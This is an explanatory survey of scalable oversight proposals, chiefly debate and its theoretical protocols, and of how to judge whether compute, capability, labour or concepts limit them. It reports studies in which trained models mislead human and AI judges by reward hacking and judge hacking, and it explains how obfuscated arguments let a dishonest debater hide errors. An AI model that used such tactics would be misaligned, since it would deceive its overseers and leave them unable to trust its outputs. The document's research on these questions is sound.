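# Alignment proposals limited by compute and model capability, and how to decide which to revisit

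## What it means for an oversight proposal to be limited by compute

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways a weaker overseer can reliably supervise a more capable AI system. Some proposals have AI systems argue with each other in front of a judge, some build a strong overseer out of many weak ones, and others rely on mathematical proof, simulation or probability theory. Critics have often objected that these proposals needed too much computation, too much expert labour, or a model that did not exist yet. A proposal that was impractical in 2018 because it needed too much computing power may be worth revisiting in 2026, but more computing power does not help a proposal that rests on a false assumption. Deciding which proposals to revisit therefore requires knowing why each one was considered impractical.

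### When the overseer cannot judge the output

Developers shape the behaviour of language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a person or another model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The model being trained or overseen is called the policy. The judge is the person or weaker model that decides whether an output is right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from human verdicts, usually through a second model trained to imitate them.

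Suppose a drug regulator asks a policy for a 400-page report on whether a new medicine damages the liver, drawing on 3,000 studies. The judge is a pharmacologist with one free afternoon, enough time to read the summary and look up a dozen citations. If the policy misread a dosage table on page 212 and the conclusion depends on that table, she will probably approve the report anyway. In training, her approval is the reward, so the algorithm reinforces whatever earned it, including confident summaries and citations that look right at a glance. The policy can learn to exploit her errors in this way without intending to deceive anyone. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns a high training reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is given, and judge hacking when those errors are a judge's.

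Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then gave readers three minutes to judge an answer and student programmers ten minutes to judge a program. After training, the approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In one of the reading set-ups, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the few simple tests an evaluator was likely to try.

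Panels of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers to the reading questions, so humans could judge these outputs given enough time. But it was impractical to have them do so for every training example.

One way to reduce the compute needed for oversight is to use a judge that takes less compute to run. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), where a model's verdict is the reward, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think it natural that developers would use the previous generation of model to judge the next. But such a judge makes errors. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school arithmetic against a range of AI judges. One problem asked for the total number of pictures drawn by three people. The trained model correctly worked out that they drew 5,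 8 and 28, but added these to 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted the answer. With a mid-sized judge, acceptance of the smaller model's answers to unseen problems rose from 57% to 91% over training, while the share that was correct fell from 33% to 25%.

Wang also ran the same recipe with the true answers as the reward. This is a case of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer against the truth. The larger policy improved by about five percentage points, a gain that no AI judge had produced. The smaller policy did not clearly improve under either reward, so its flat accuracy cannot be blamed on the judges. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers should use an answer key where one exists. Their examples of tasks without one include open-ended research and summarizing long documents. The liver report is another such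 task, because whoever commissioned it did not have the answers.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions of scalable oversight, which address different parts of the pharmacologist's problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) describe it as making effective use of limited amounts of human oversight, which fits her having only a single afternoon. Bowman and colleagues (2022) describe it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills, in which case even a free month might not help her.

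### The proposals and the objections to them

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The hope is that the judge can recognise a mistake she would never have found herself once one system points out the other's error. OpenAI's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) warned that the machine learning of the time might be too weak to bring out the problems that matter, and suggested that people play the debaters instead. A speaker in the later talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* expected that debate training can be made competitive, but perhaps only by organisations with many staff and a lot of compute.

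Amplification, developed by Paul Christiano, answers a hard question by splitting it into easier subquestions, giving these to many copies of a weaker person or model, and combining the answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) raised several objections in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. He argued that perfectly imitating a human helper would take a lot of compute, and that each helper could work for only a day because nobody could collect enough training examples of people working for a month. He also argued that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole if no part understands what the whole is doing. Christiano agreed that these were legitimate difficulties but disagreed about how hard they are.

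Two further proposals use formal verification, which means proving with machine-checked mathematics that a system meets an exact specification of what it must or must not do. The first would prove how a neural network behaves on every possible input. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for existing tools. The second would prove a system safe relative to a mathematical model of the world. Hatfield-Dodds objects that someone would still have to show that the world model matches the world, a problem unrelated to the network's size. Andrew Dickson (2024) adds in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete symbolic rules, and that even if such rules existed, data on initial conditions would be too poor for strong guarantees.

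Proposals for large-scale simulation would test an AI system in an artificial world before anyone trusts it in the real one, or simulate people thinking a question through at length. The compute they need depends almost entirely on how detailed the simulation is. A commenter on Dickson's post reports that simulating a single oxygen nucleus from the underlying theory of quarks is well beyond current supercomputers, so a usable simulation has to work from coarser rules that somebody chooses.

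Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI is based on Bayesian averaging over explanations. Ideally, it would weight every explanation of the evidence by how well the evidence supports it, then estimate an action's risk as the share of the total weight on explanations that predict harm. Nobody can list every explanation, so a neural network would approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to converge on the correct prediction as computation grows. Whether this convergence can be proved is an open question, according to the 2025 post *The Sweet Lesson*.

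### Four kinds of limit

These objections are about different shortages, and it helps to have a word for each.

A proposal is compute-limited if its guarantee or performance would hold with enough computation. For example, exact averaging over a known list of explanations is compute-limited when the only obstacle is the length of the list. A proposal is capability-limited if it needs a model that can do a task earlier models could not. Debate in 2019 needed AI debaters that could find real flaws in an argument, and running a weak debater a thousand times might not produce one good objection.

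Labour-limited proposals need more skilled human work than anyone could pay for. For example, in the reading judgments that Wen and colleagues collected, untimed panels got the answers right but were too expensive to use for training. Concept-limited proposals rest on a false assumption or lack a needed definition, so they fail even with unlimited compute, model capability and labour.

The same method can face different limits depending on what it is used for. In a comment on Dickson's post, Steve Omohundro, who advocates provably safe infrastructure, says that humans can already design systems with proofs of specified safety properties, but that the work is so laborious that people attempt it only when the stakes are high. He expects AI to make it fast and cheap. Labour is plausibly the limit for a property such as "this program never writes outside its own memory". Another commenter asks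 how anyone would specify that a program never triggers an unknown bug in another party's database server through a series of ordinary requests. Making proofs easier to produce does not help there, because nobody can write down the statement to prove.

A proposal can also have several limits at once. Yudkowsky's case against amplification includes objections about cost, labour and whether the basic assumption is true, and abundant compute answers only the objection about cost. Probably the most common way to be too optimistic about an old proposal is to see that its best-known objection no longer applies and overlook a lesser-known one that was enough on its own to defeat the proposal.

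### Error as a function of budget

The distinction can be put more exactly. Let *B* be the computation spent on oversight, and let ε(*B*) be the probability that the process approves a wrong output from a policy that has trained against it. A proposal then amounts to a claim of this form:

If conditions *C* hold, then ε(*B*) ≤ *f*(*B*), where *f* falls as *B* grows.

For a debate about the liver report, *C* might be the claim that whenever the report contains a serious mistake, the opponent can find it and point the pharmacologist to a passage she can check. If *C* is false, the bound *f* gives no information.

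Suppose the acceptable error is 1% and there is enough compute for an AI checker to make 10,000 full passes over the report. Three invented curves show how the error could change as the number of passes grows. Each starts at 50% for a single pass.

| Passes (*B*) | Curve 1: 0.5/√*B* | Curve 2: halves with each 1,000-fold rise in *B* | Curve 3: 0.08 + 0.42/√*B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
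| 100 | 5% | 31% | 12.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 20% | 8.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 12.5% | 8.04% |

The error on curve 1 falls to 1% at 2,500 passes. The regulator can afford that many, so the proposal is practical now even if it wasn't ten years ago. Curve 2 reaches 1% only at about 8.5 × 10^16 passes. If the price of a pass halved every year, the regulator would have to wait 43 years to afford that. Curve 3 never reaches 1%, because its error levels off at 8%.

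Curves 1 and 2 both describe compute-limited proposals, and differ only in whether anyone can afford the compute. In Curve 3, the error floor depends on the checker and the amount of human help, so we can classify the proposal by what would lower the floor to an acceptable error. If a better model would, the proposal is capability-limited; if more expert hours would, it is labour-limited. If no model or amount of expert help would, it is concept-limited.

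Curves 2 and 3 have the same error at the first pass, but curve 3 has the lower error at every larger budget in the table, and curve 2 does not overtake it until about 85 million passes. A researcher with a modest budget who picked the method with the lower error would therefore pick the one that can never work. A few measurements at small budgets are not enough to tell a floor from a slow decline, which takes tests designed for the purpose.

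In Wang's experiments, judges from one model family with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters accepted 99%, 86% and 47% of the smaller policy's wrong answers late in training. But judges of 7 and 8 billion parameters from two other families accepted 89% and 76%, so size explains only part of the difference between judges. Three points from one family are also too few to show whether the acceptance rate would keep falling towards zero as judges get larger.

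The talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* describes problems that resisted more than a decade of research and were then solved with more computation and data. But nobody knows how to eliminate adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network go wrong, even after some 10,000 papers. That record does not prove that some of these errors will persist at any scale, though it is a reason not to assume that scale will remove them.

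### The Bitter Lesson and the Sweet Lesson

The reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton makes the general case for betting on computation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He finds that over 70 years of AI research, general methods able to use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge of the subject. In 1997 a program using massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same pattern appeared in Go about 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton argues that building in human knowledge helps at first but progress then levels off, while search and learning keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

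Sutton's lesson is about making systems capable. Search and learning worked in chess because the result of each game is a reliable score that is easy to get. The pharmacologist has no such score. So the lesson applies to oversight only for methods that can turn computation into a trustworthy verdict.

*The Sweet Lesson* makes that a requirement: solutions to AI safety should themselves improve with computation. Debate qualifies if a longer, deeper debate gives more confidence in the result, and Scientist AI qualifies if its risk estimates become more reliable the longer it runs. The post borrows a division of labour from Geoffrey Irving, one of the originators of debate. Theory should work out what a method does in the limit, given enough computation and data, and experiments should check whether the conditions that the theory needs hold in practice. In the notation above, theorists study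 *f* and experimenters study *C*. (The similarly named *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024) is about choosing problems instead. It advises safety researchers to leave alone the ones that shrink as models become more capable.)

*High-Compute Alignment & Control* (Noam Brown, 2025) presents a stronger version on behalf of Stephen McAleer, though Brown disagrees with parts of it. McAleer thinks a little alignment training at the end is not enough for agents that have been through a great deal of reinforcement learning. He would use compute to make a grader robust, by training a second model to fool it on tasks where the truth is known. Brown points out that a grader that is reliable on those tasks may be unreliable on tasks without an answer key. This is a doubt about *C*, which more compute does not resolve.

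One objection readers raised to *The Sweet Lesson* is that RLHF also "improves" with computation. As training goes on, the measured reward keeps rising, but the true quality eventually falls. A larger reward model narrows this gap, so it matters whether the extra computation goes to the overseer or to the policy.

The other reply is that "scalable" in scalable oversight refers to extending human-level oversight to systems beyond human level, which the commenter distinguishes from reliably converting computation into alignment. Debate and amplification often do both, so the two are easy to confuse, but a method can do one without the other. A thousand passes over the liver report might catch every kind of mistake the checker can recognise and still miss all the others. Omohundro describes an untrusted AI that supplies a design with a proof, which a simple trusted program then checks using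 little computation. If the specification is right, this works for a far more capable designer with hardly any extra computation by the overseer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists more computation for weaker overseers, alongside debate, as a common theme of the field, and cautions that such techniques might not scale to superhuman systems.

### Supply at the end of 2026

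By December 2026, far more resources are available for oversight than in 2018 or 2019. Agents work on one task for many hours, developers run them in teams of thousands, and the best models often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. This eases shortages of capability and labour as well as computation, since a model that can do a day of expert work can also spend a day checking such work. But these agents also produce far more work to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, from October 2026, reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, and no literature on how people could keep up with the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research generates.

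## Debate in theory: what the rules guarantee and at what cost

Debate is a game, and whether the pharmacologist's verdict on the liver report can be trusted depends on the game's rules. Since 2018, theorists have worked out fairly precisely what different rules guarantee, how much work each player has to do, and which arguments the known rules cannot handle.

### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, gave the original rules:

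1. Two debaters see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may state the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave her the most useful true information.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as possible.

By convention the debaters are called Alice and Bob. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer, he wins. The debate has followed a single path through an enormous tree of possible points and counterpoints.

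One path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters play well, which explains some rules that would seem harsh in a debate between people. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses, because Bob's reply was good enough against her original answer. A debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, even if ten others are left unrefuted. But neither debater has to defend a falsehood, since both choose their own answers. Developers would run these debates during training, and afterwards the model can give its answer and stop at step 2.

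All this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. They consider whether this is true an empirical question, and the answer may vary by type of task.

### What perfect players could achieve

Irving and colleagues studied what the game could do at its best by replacing the human judge with *H*, a program that runs in polynomial time, and giving the debaters unlimited computing power. A polynomial-time program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. This is the usual stand-in for "feasible" in the theory of computation.

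On its own, *H* can answer only the questions that a polynomial-time program can solve, a class known as P. If Alice may make one statement, *H* can also handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, like a completed sudoku. If Bob may reply, the answer to question *q* is yes exactly when there is a statement *x* by Alice such that, for every reply *y* by Bob, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1. Each further turn adds a "there is" or "for every" to the chain. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can handle PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because a textbook theorem already shows that such chains can express every PSPACE problem.

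For example, suppose Alice says there are 170 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. The true figures are 95 up to 500 and 73 above it, so to reach 170 she has to lie about at least one half. She says 95 and 75, and Bob points to the upper half. She then has to split that range at 750, and Bob again points to the part she has lied about. After about ten splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and one easy test of whether that number is prime. A thousand splits would settle the count of primes among all numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, of which there are roughly 10^301.

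Bob's part is hard, because to know which half Alice lied about, he needs the correct count for it. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes exactly takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps for numbers of *n* binary digits. With *n* = 1,000 that is 2^500 steps, which no computer will ever perform. The PSPACE result therefore requires debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and do not expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They conclude from it that a weak judge need not be what limits the system.

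They also needed the debaters to be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob could not refute. Developers can arrange this by using the same network for both sides.

### Obfuscated arguments

Equal strength between the debaters turned out not to be enough. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics problems in which people played both debaters. The dishonest debater could often construct an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument split into so many steps that neither the opponent nor the judge can find the faulty one.

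The standard illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the candidate factors up to its square root into 99 ranges and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that exactly one of these 99 assertions is false, but neither knows which. Bob can only guess at a range, which Alice then divides into 99 smaller ones, and this repeats until a single number is left. The judge checks that number, almost certainly finds that it is not a factor, and declares Alice the winner.

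Bob can protest that the argument must contain a mistake, but a dishonest opponent can make the same protest about any long honest argument. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says that each step is very likely right, and another who says that some step is wrong but cannot say which. Barnes and Christiano doubted that the factoring example would cause trouble, since Bob could probably convince a judge that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little. The physics arguments worried them more, because they could find nothing that distinguished the dishonest ones from the honest ones.

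To construct one, they have the dishonest debater pick a related claim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. She asserts the claim, argues that it supports her answer, and repeats. If her answer is wrong, then after ten such claims her argument rests on about five false ones, and she need not know which. Honest arguments were also unwieldy, with two argument trees reaching around 30 nodes when less than half of each was written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of an individual step to side with the honest debater.

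Giving both debaters more compute doesn't solve this problem. Writing out a list of ranges takes little more work for a longer number, while finding a factor takes enormously more. If both debaters become ten times as powerful, Bob can factor slightly longer numbers, but Alice can switch to even longer ones. Bob would need a huge advantage over Alice, but the game requires an even match. Barnes and Christiano point out that if there is enough compute to check every step, the debaters might as well write out their whole proofs and have a checker read them.

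In the notation of the previous section, debate's condition *C* was that an opponent can find the flaw in a false argument. This is false in general for evenly matched debaters with finite power, so the original proposal is concept-limited. Barnes and Christiano concluded that bounded debaters can establish only what fits in the class MA, which is roughly the set of questions with a written proof short enough for a polynomial-time checker to read. MA is much smaller than PSPACE. It also leaves out a good deal of what experts know, because an expert is often justified in being 90% sure of something without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check.

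### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) accepted that restriction and asked how little human judgment is enough under it. They required that the honest debater be able to win using a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has *T* steps, each debater does work roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, and the judge needs only a constant number of human verdicts. Obfuscation fails because every step is written out and an honest Bob has time to go through them all.

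Debate must also handle randomness, both in human verdicts, which vary from person to person, and in the world. Irving and colleagues had noticed that a dishonest Alice could choose the random events in a simulation so that each one looks plausible but the outcome is wildly improbable. The 2023 protocol prevents this by having each debater supply a random number at every step and using the sum of the two, so that neither controls the result. To account for differences between people, Alice also states how likely a person would be to give each verdict. Suppose she is reviewing the research on caffeine and learning, leaves out one study, and predicts that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge polls raters about that study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

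This version also assumes that the final answer is not too sensitive to small changes in human verdicts: if every verdict becomes up to 1% more or less likely, the probability of the final answer may change by at most *K*%. The number of human verdicts then grows with *K*² but does not depend on the length of the argument. Even so, with the constants printed in the protocol and *K* = 1, a single disputed step requires about 20 million samples of human judgment. Nobody chose those constants to minimize the number of samples, and a careful engineer could surely reduce them a great deal. But the theorem describes only how the number of judgments grows, so it can't be used to estimate how many an actual debate would need.

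The larger burden falls on Alice, who has to write everything down. For a big change to a piece of software, she would have to document how and why every part works in enough detail to answer any reasonable criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be infeasible because reasoning that is short in a form another AI could judge may be far too long to produce in a form a human could judge. To avoid writing out the long version, debaters would have to break the problem into parts and explore only some of them, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

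### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's role. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, now gives each one a probability of being true instead of having to say which is false. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

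In the earlier example with 99 ranges, Bob says that each range has a 1 in 99 chance of containing a factor. Alice has to pick a range where he is badly wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. She will almost certainly pick an empty range, where his estimate is off by only about one percentage point. Her reward is proportional to the size of his error, so the ignorance that protected her under the old rules now leaves her with almost no reward.

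The scoring lets an honest Alice beat a Bob who doubts everything. Suppose Bob gives a true claim only a 30% chance of being true. Alice says this is too low and breaks the claim into subclaims. If Bob's probabilities for the subclaims imply that the original claim is 60% likely, he has contradicted himself, and Alice collects a reward for the difference. If he stays consistent, he has to keep giving probabilities that are too low until the last round, when a human verdict shows that they are wrong. The rewards grow from round to round so that catching him late makes up for whatever Alice lost earlier.

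The method works only for stable arguments, in which small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims cannot greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this with a number ρ. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε. Without this limit, a dishonest Bob could spread his error over many subclaims, each only slightly off, with almost no penalty.

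Stability matters only when Alice is honest, because a false argument loses on average whether or not it is stable. If her argument is true but unstable, she will probably lose, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting arguments. Alice would also lose if she argued that a number was prime by listing empty ranges, even if it really was prime. She would need a better argument, such as a proof that the primality test is correct.

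This result warrants caution. The 2025 version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and corrected it in a version of July 2026. The computation Bob needs also rises very steeply with the number of subclaims at each step. The bound contains a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten and around 10^89 for 99. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The proof describes a procedure that would find a good strategy for Bob, which shows that such a strategy exists. But nobody can run the procedure, because each step requires knowing the true answers, so training would have to find the strategy some other way.

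### Sampling when one lie is not enough

The researchers who corrected the theorem, together with Jonah Brown-Cohen, one of its original authors, published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026). Bob no longer gives probabilities. He either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses at once, or picks one of her subclaims at random, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

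Suppose Alice, an AI research agent, claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept the claim if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support the assumption. She says that 66 of them meet this standard. A majority is 50, so if the assumption lacks one, at most 49 papers meet the standard and Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, just over 1 in 4, of finding a paper she is wrong about. After 16 independent picks, the chance that he has missed all of them is at most about 1%.

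This deals with obfuscation differently. Alice can still hide an error so well that nobody could find it by reasoning. But to make a false conclusion look well supported, she has to hide 17 such errors among 66 papers, and random sampling finds errors this common.

The reciprocal of Bob's chance is called the fractional block sensitivity of the argument. Li and colleagues write it as ρ because it equals the stability number in the previous protocol. For any rule that combines subclaims into a conclusion, each subclaim *i* gets a weight *t_i* ≥ 0, so that every set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The value of ρ is the smallest possible sum of these weights. Bob picks subclaim *i* with probability *t_i*/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, reversing all her false subclaims would overturn it, so those subclaims have a total weight of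 at least 1, and Bob hits one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example, each of the 66 papers has weight 1/17, so the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues get 4 because they use exact fractions of the papers, two thirds and one half.

A single paper may be too much for a human to judge. Alice then has to break the claim about that paper into subclaims, and Bob samples again. With three levels of sampling and 99 subclaims at each, reading everything would mean checking 99³ = 970,299 items at the bottom. If the original claim is false and the sensitivity is 4 at each level, Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false subclaim each time he samples, so a full run has at least a 1/4³ = 1/64 chance of ending at a false item. Finding one therefore takes about 64 runs on average, multiplied by a logarithmic factor that depends on how sure the judge wants to be. For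 99% confidence, the judge needs 293 runs, more than 3,000 times fewer than the number of items at the bottom.

Alice would lose immediately if she claimed that exactly 50 of the 99 papers supported her. One false paper among the 50 would overturn the conclusion, so she would need to hide only one lie. Bob would have a 1 in 50 chance of picking it, and the sensitivity would be 50. The table shows what happens when arguments like this are stacked three levels deep.

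| Alice's claim at each level | Sensitivity | Chance that one run catches a lie | Runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 99 papers, majority needed | 2.6 | 1 in 17 | 77 |
| 66 of 99 papers, majority needed | 4 | 1 in 64 | 293 |
| 50 of 99 papers, majority needed | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 576,000 |
| All 99 steps must be right | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 4.5 million |

In the bottom row, sampling takes more work than reading everything once. Li and colleagues argue that ruling out fragile claims is still reasonable when people's judgments are fuzzy. If raters wrongly accept 2% of papers, a list of 50 approved papers will contain one bad paper on average, so a majority of exactly 50 is weak evidence even when everyone is honest.

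The restriction excludes some important arguments. Every step of a mathematical proof must be right, so a proof with 1,000 steps has a sensitivity of 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling such steps separately, with machine-checked proofs. The liver report is a harder case because its conclusion depended on one dosage table on page 212, and no machine can prove that someone read a table correctly. To pass Bob's check, Alice would have to find a less fragile argument, perhaps by drawing on several independent sources for the dosage. If there is only one source, she cannot establish her conclusion under these rules, even if it is true.

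Within these limits, the new protocol is still a clear improvement. Its guarantee holds for each question rather than on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Under the 2025 rules, Bob's winning strategy depended on Alice's, and Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable without that dependence. For arguments that pass the check, the chance that a lie survives *B* runs is at most (1 − ρ^(−*d*))^*B*, where *d* is the number of levels. This bound falls towards zero as *B* grows, so debate is compute-limited for such arguments, provided the human verdicts at the bottom are right.

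### The limit set by treating human judgment as a black box

Li and colleagues also proved that nobody can do much better without new assumptions. Suppose the most stable way to break down a particular claim has sensitivity ρ at each of *d* levels, and the items at the bottom are all different questions. Then any protocol that is right with probability 1 − ε must consult human judgment at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* times. With ρ = 4, *d* = 3 and an error of 1%, that is 63 consultations. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and can see the whole structure of the argument. For any checker that makes fewer consultations, there is some set of bottom items that would change the conclusion and that the checker would probably never look at.

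The count includes Bob's consultations as well as the judge's. Each time Bob uses what he has learned about people to predict a verdict, that counts as a consultation. Doubly-efficient debate therefore doesn't contradict the bound. It can reduce the judge's own consultations to one, but the debaters still have to work through all 970,299 items.

The proof, like all earlier theory of debate, treats human judgment as a black box that the players can question but cannot look inside. Seeing inside would help enormously. A 1992 theorem shows that a single untrusted prover, with no opponent, can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any PSPACE problem. But the checker needs an exact description of the computation, and the theorem fails if the computation calls a black box. To apply the theorem to human judgment, the players would need something like the code that a person's mind runs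 on, which Li and colleagues think implausible.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate relies on two AI systems of equal ability, one of which tells the truth, and ask what a single system could prove on its own. It cannot prove everything, because when a conclusion depends on every one of a long list of human verdicts being right, the checker has to verify them all. But they found two cases in which one prover is enough. In the first, the conclusion stays the same when a small fraction of the verdicts change, so the checker can test a sample. They suggest making ordinary tasks robust in this way by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority. In the second, the black box that supplies the verdicts follows a simple algebraic rule (a low-degree polynomial), and the checker needs to consult it only once.

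The work of Chen and colleagues makes it unclear why a second debater is needed. In the October 2026 protocol, Bob never has to find a flaw. He calculates some weights and draws a random number, which a short program could do for a simple rule such as a majority vote. Li and colleagues guarantee something closer to a financial audit than to a debate. A Bob who could often spot real errors would need far fewer runs, but no theorem shows that he can. That depends on how capable actual models are, which only experiments can determine.

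### How little the judge has to read

The judge may need to do only a tiny share of the work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the fewest bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right answer.

Their basic result concerns circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates with two inputs each. If a circuit with *s* gates computes the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. The proof takes only a few lines:

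- Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit, including the last one, which gives the answer.
- If that answer is wrong, at least one gate's output does not follow from its two inputs. Otherwise every value from the question upwards would be correct, and so would the answer.
- Bob writes the number of such a gate, which takes log₂ *s* bits.
- The judge reads that number, then reads the gate's output and its two inputs, which are three more bits, and checks whether they match. If Alice was honest, they match whichever gate Bob names.

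For a billion gates, log₂ *s* is just under 30, so the judge reads 33 bits. A circuit a thousand times larger would add only ten more. If the answer can depend on every bit of an *n*-bit question, the judge has to read at least log₂ *n* bits, or about 20 for a million-bit question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied the same trick to the judge's own calculation and showed that a number of bits proportional to log *n* is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide.

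Although the judge reads only a few bits, the debaters still do a lot of computation. Alice writes a billion values, and Bob has to find the wrong one among them. A computer can easily do this for a circuit with a billion gates. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, however, the result again relies on debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited power as an open problem. The theory also assumes that anyone can read a bit without error. For the pharmacologist, the equivalent of reading a bit might be deciding whether a study was properly designed, which could take her an hour, and she could get it wrong.

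### Whether debaters can learn to play well

These results all describe the best strategies for players who already know the game's rules and judge. But debate is meant to train models, which start out not knowing how the judge will react. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) pointed out that debaters may never find a winning strategy even when one exists.

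In this model, each round brings a new question. Alice proposes an answer, and the two debaters exchange arguments. They then learn the judge's verdict, but never the correct answer. A round counts as a mistake if Alice's answer is wrong, regardless of the verdict.

In one example from Lechner and colleagues, a single question is asked repeatedly, and Alice can make one of two arguments. The first always leads the judge to the truth. With the second, the judge gives whatever verdict Bob's reply supports. Suppose Alice starts with the wrong answer and the second argument, and Bob agrees with her every time. She wins every round, so she has no reason to change and stays wrong forever. Lechner and colleagues show that if Bob's goal is to keep his losses low in the worst case, this strategy is as good as any other, because against a perfect Alice he would lose every round anyway. The remedy is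 to count only the losses Bob could have avoided, which reduces the expected number of mistakes in this example from at least a quarter of all rounds to at most 1.5 in total.

Even with the better goal, debaters who compete can make more mistakes than debaters who cooperate. In another example, the correct answer is "no" to every question but one, while the argument that will persuade the judge changes unpredictably from question to question. Debaters trying to win verdicts cannot learn which argument will persuade the judge, and in the worst case they are wrong in half of all rounds. Debaters who cooperate to get the answers right can ignore the verdicts on those questions and make at most one mistake.

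Lechner and colleagues conclude that developers should look at training with cooperating models. This advice is useful if the models are already truth-seeking, but scalable oversight exists because developers can't assume that. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both appear honest, but rejected the idea because the two could agree on a consistent set of lies. Cooperation removes the opponent meant to expose those lies. The result does show that having an opponent impairs learning, an effect earlier theory had not measured.

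Lechner and colleagues' result on faulty judges matters more for practice. Let *d* be the number of mistakes that the best cooperating debaters may have to make before they learn the task, when every verdict is correct. If *k* verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes can rise to the order of *dk*. They also give a learning method that makes at most 16*dk* mistakes in expectation. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each guess, *k* wrong labels add only about *k* mistakes, plus smaller terms.

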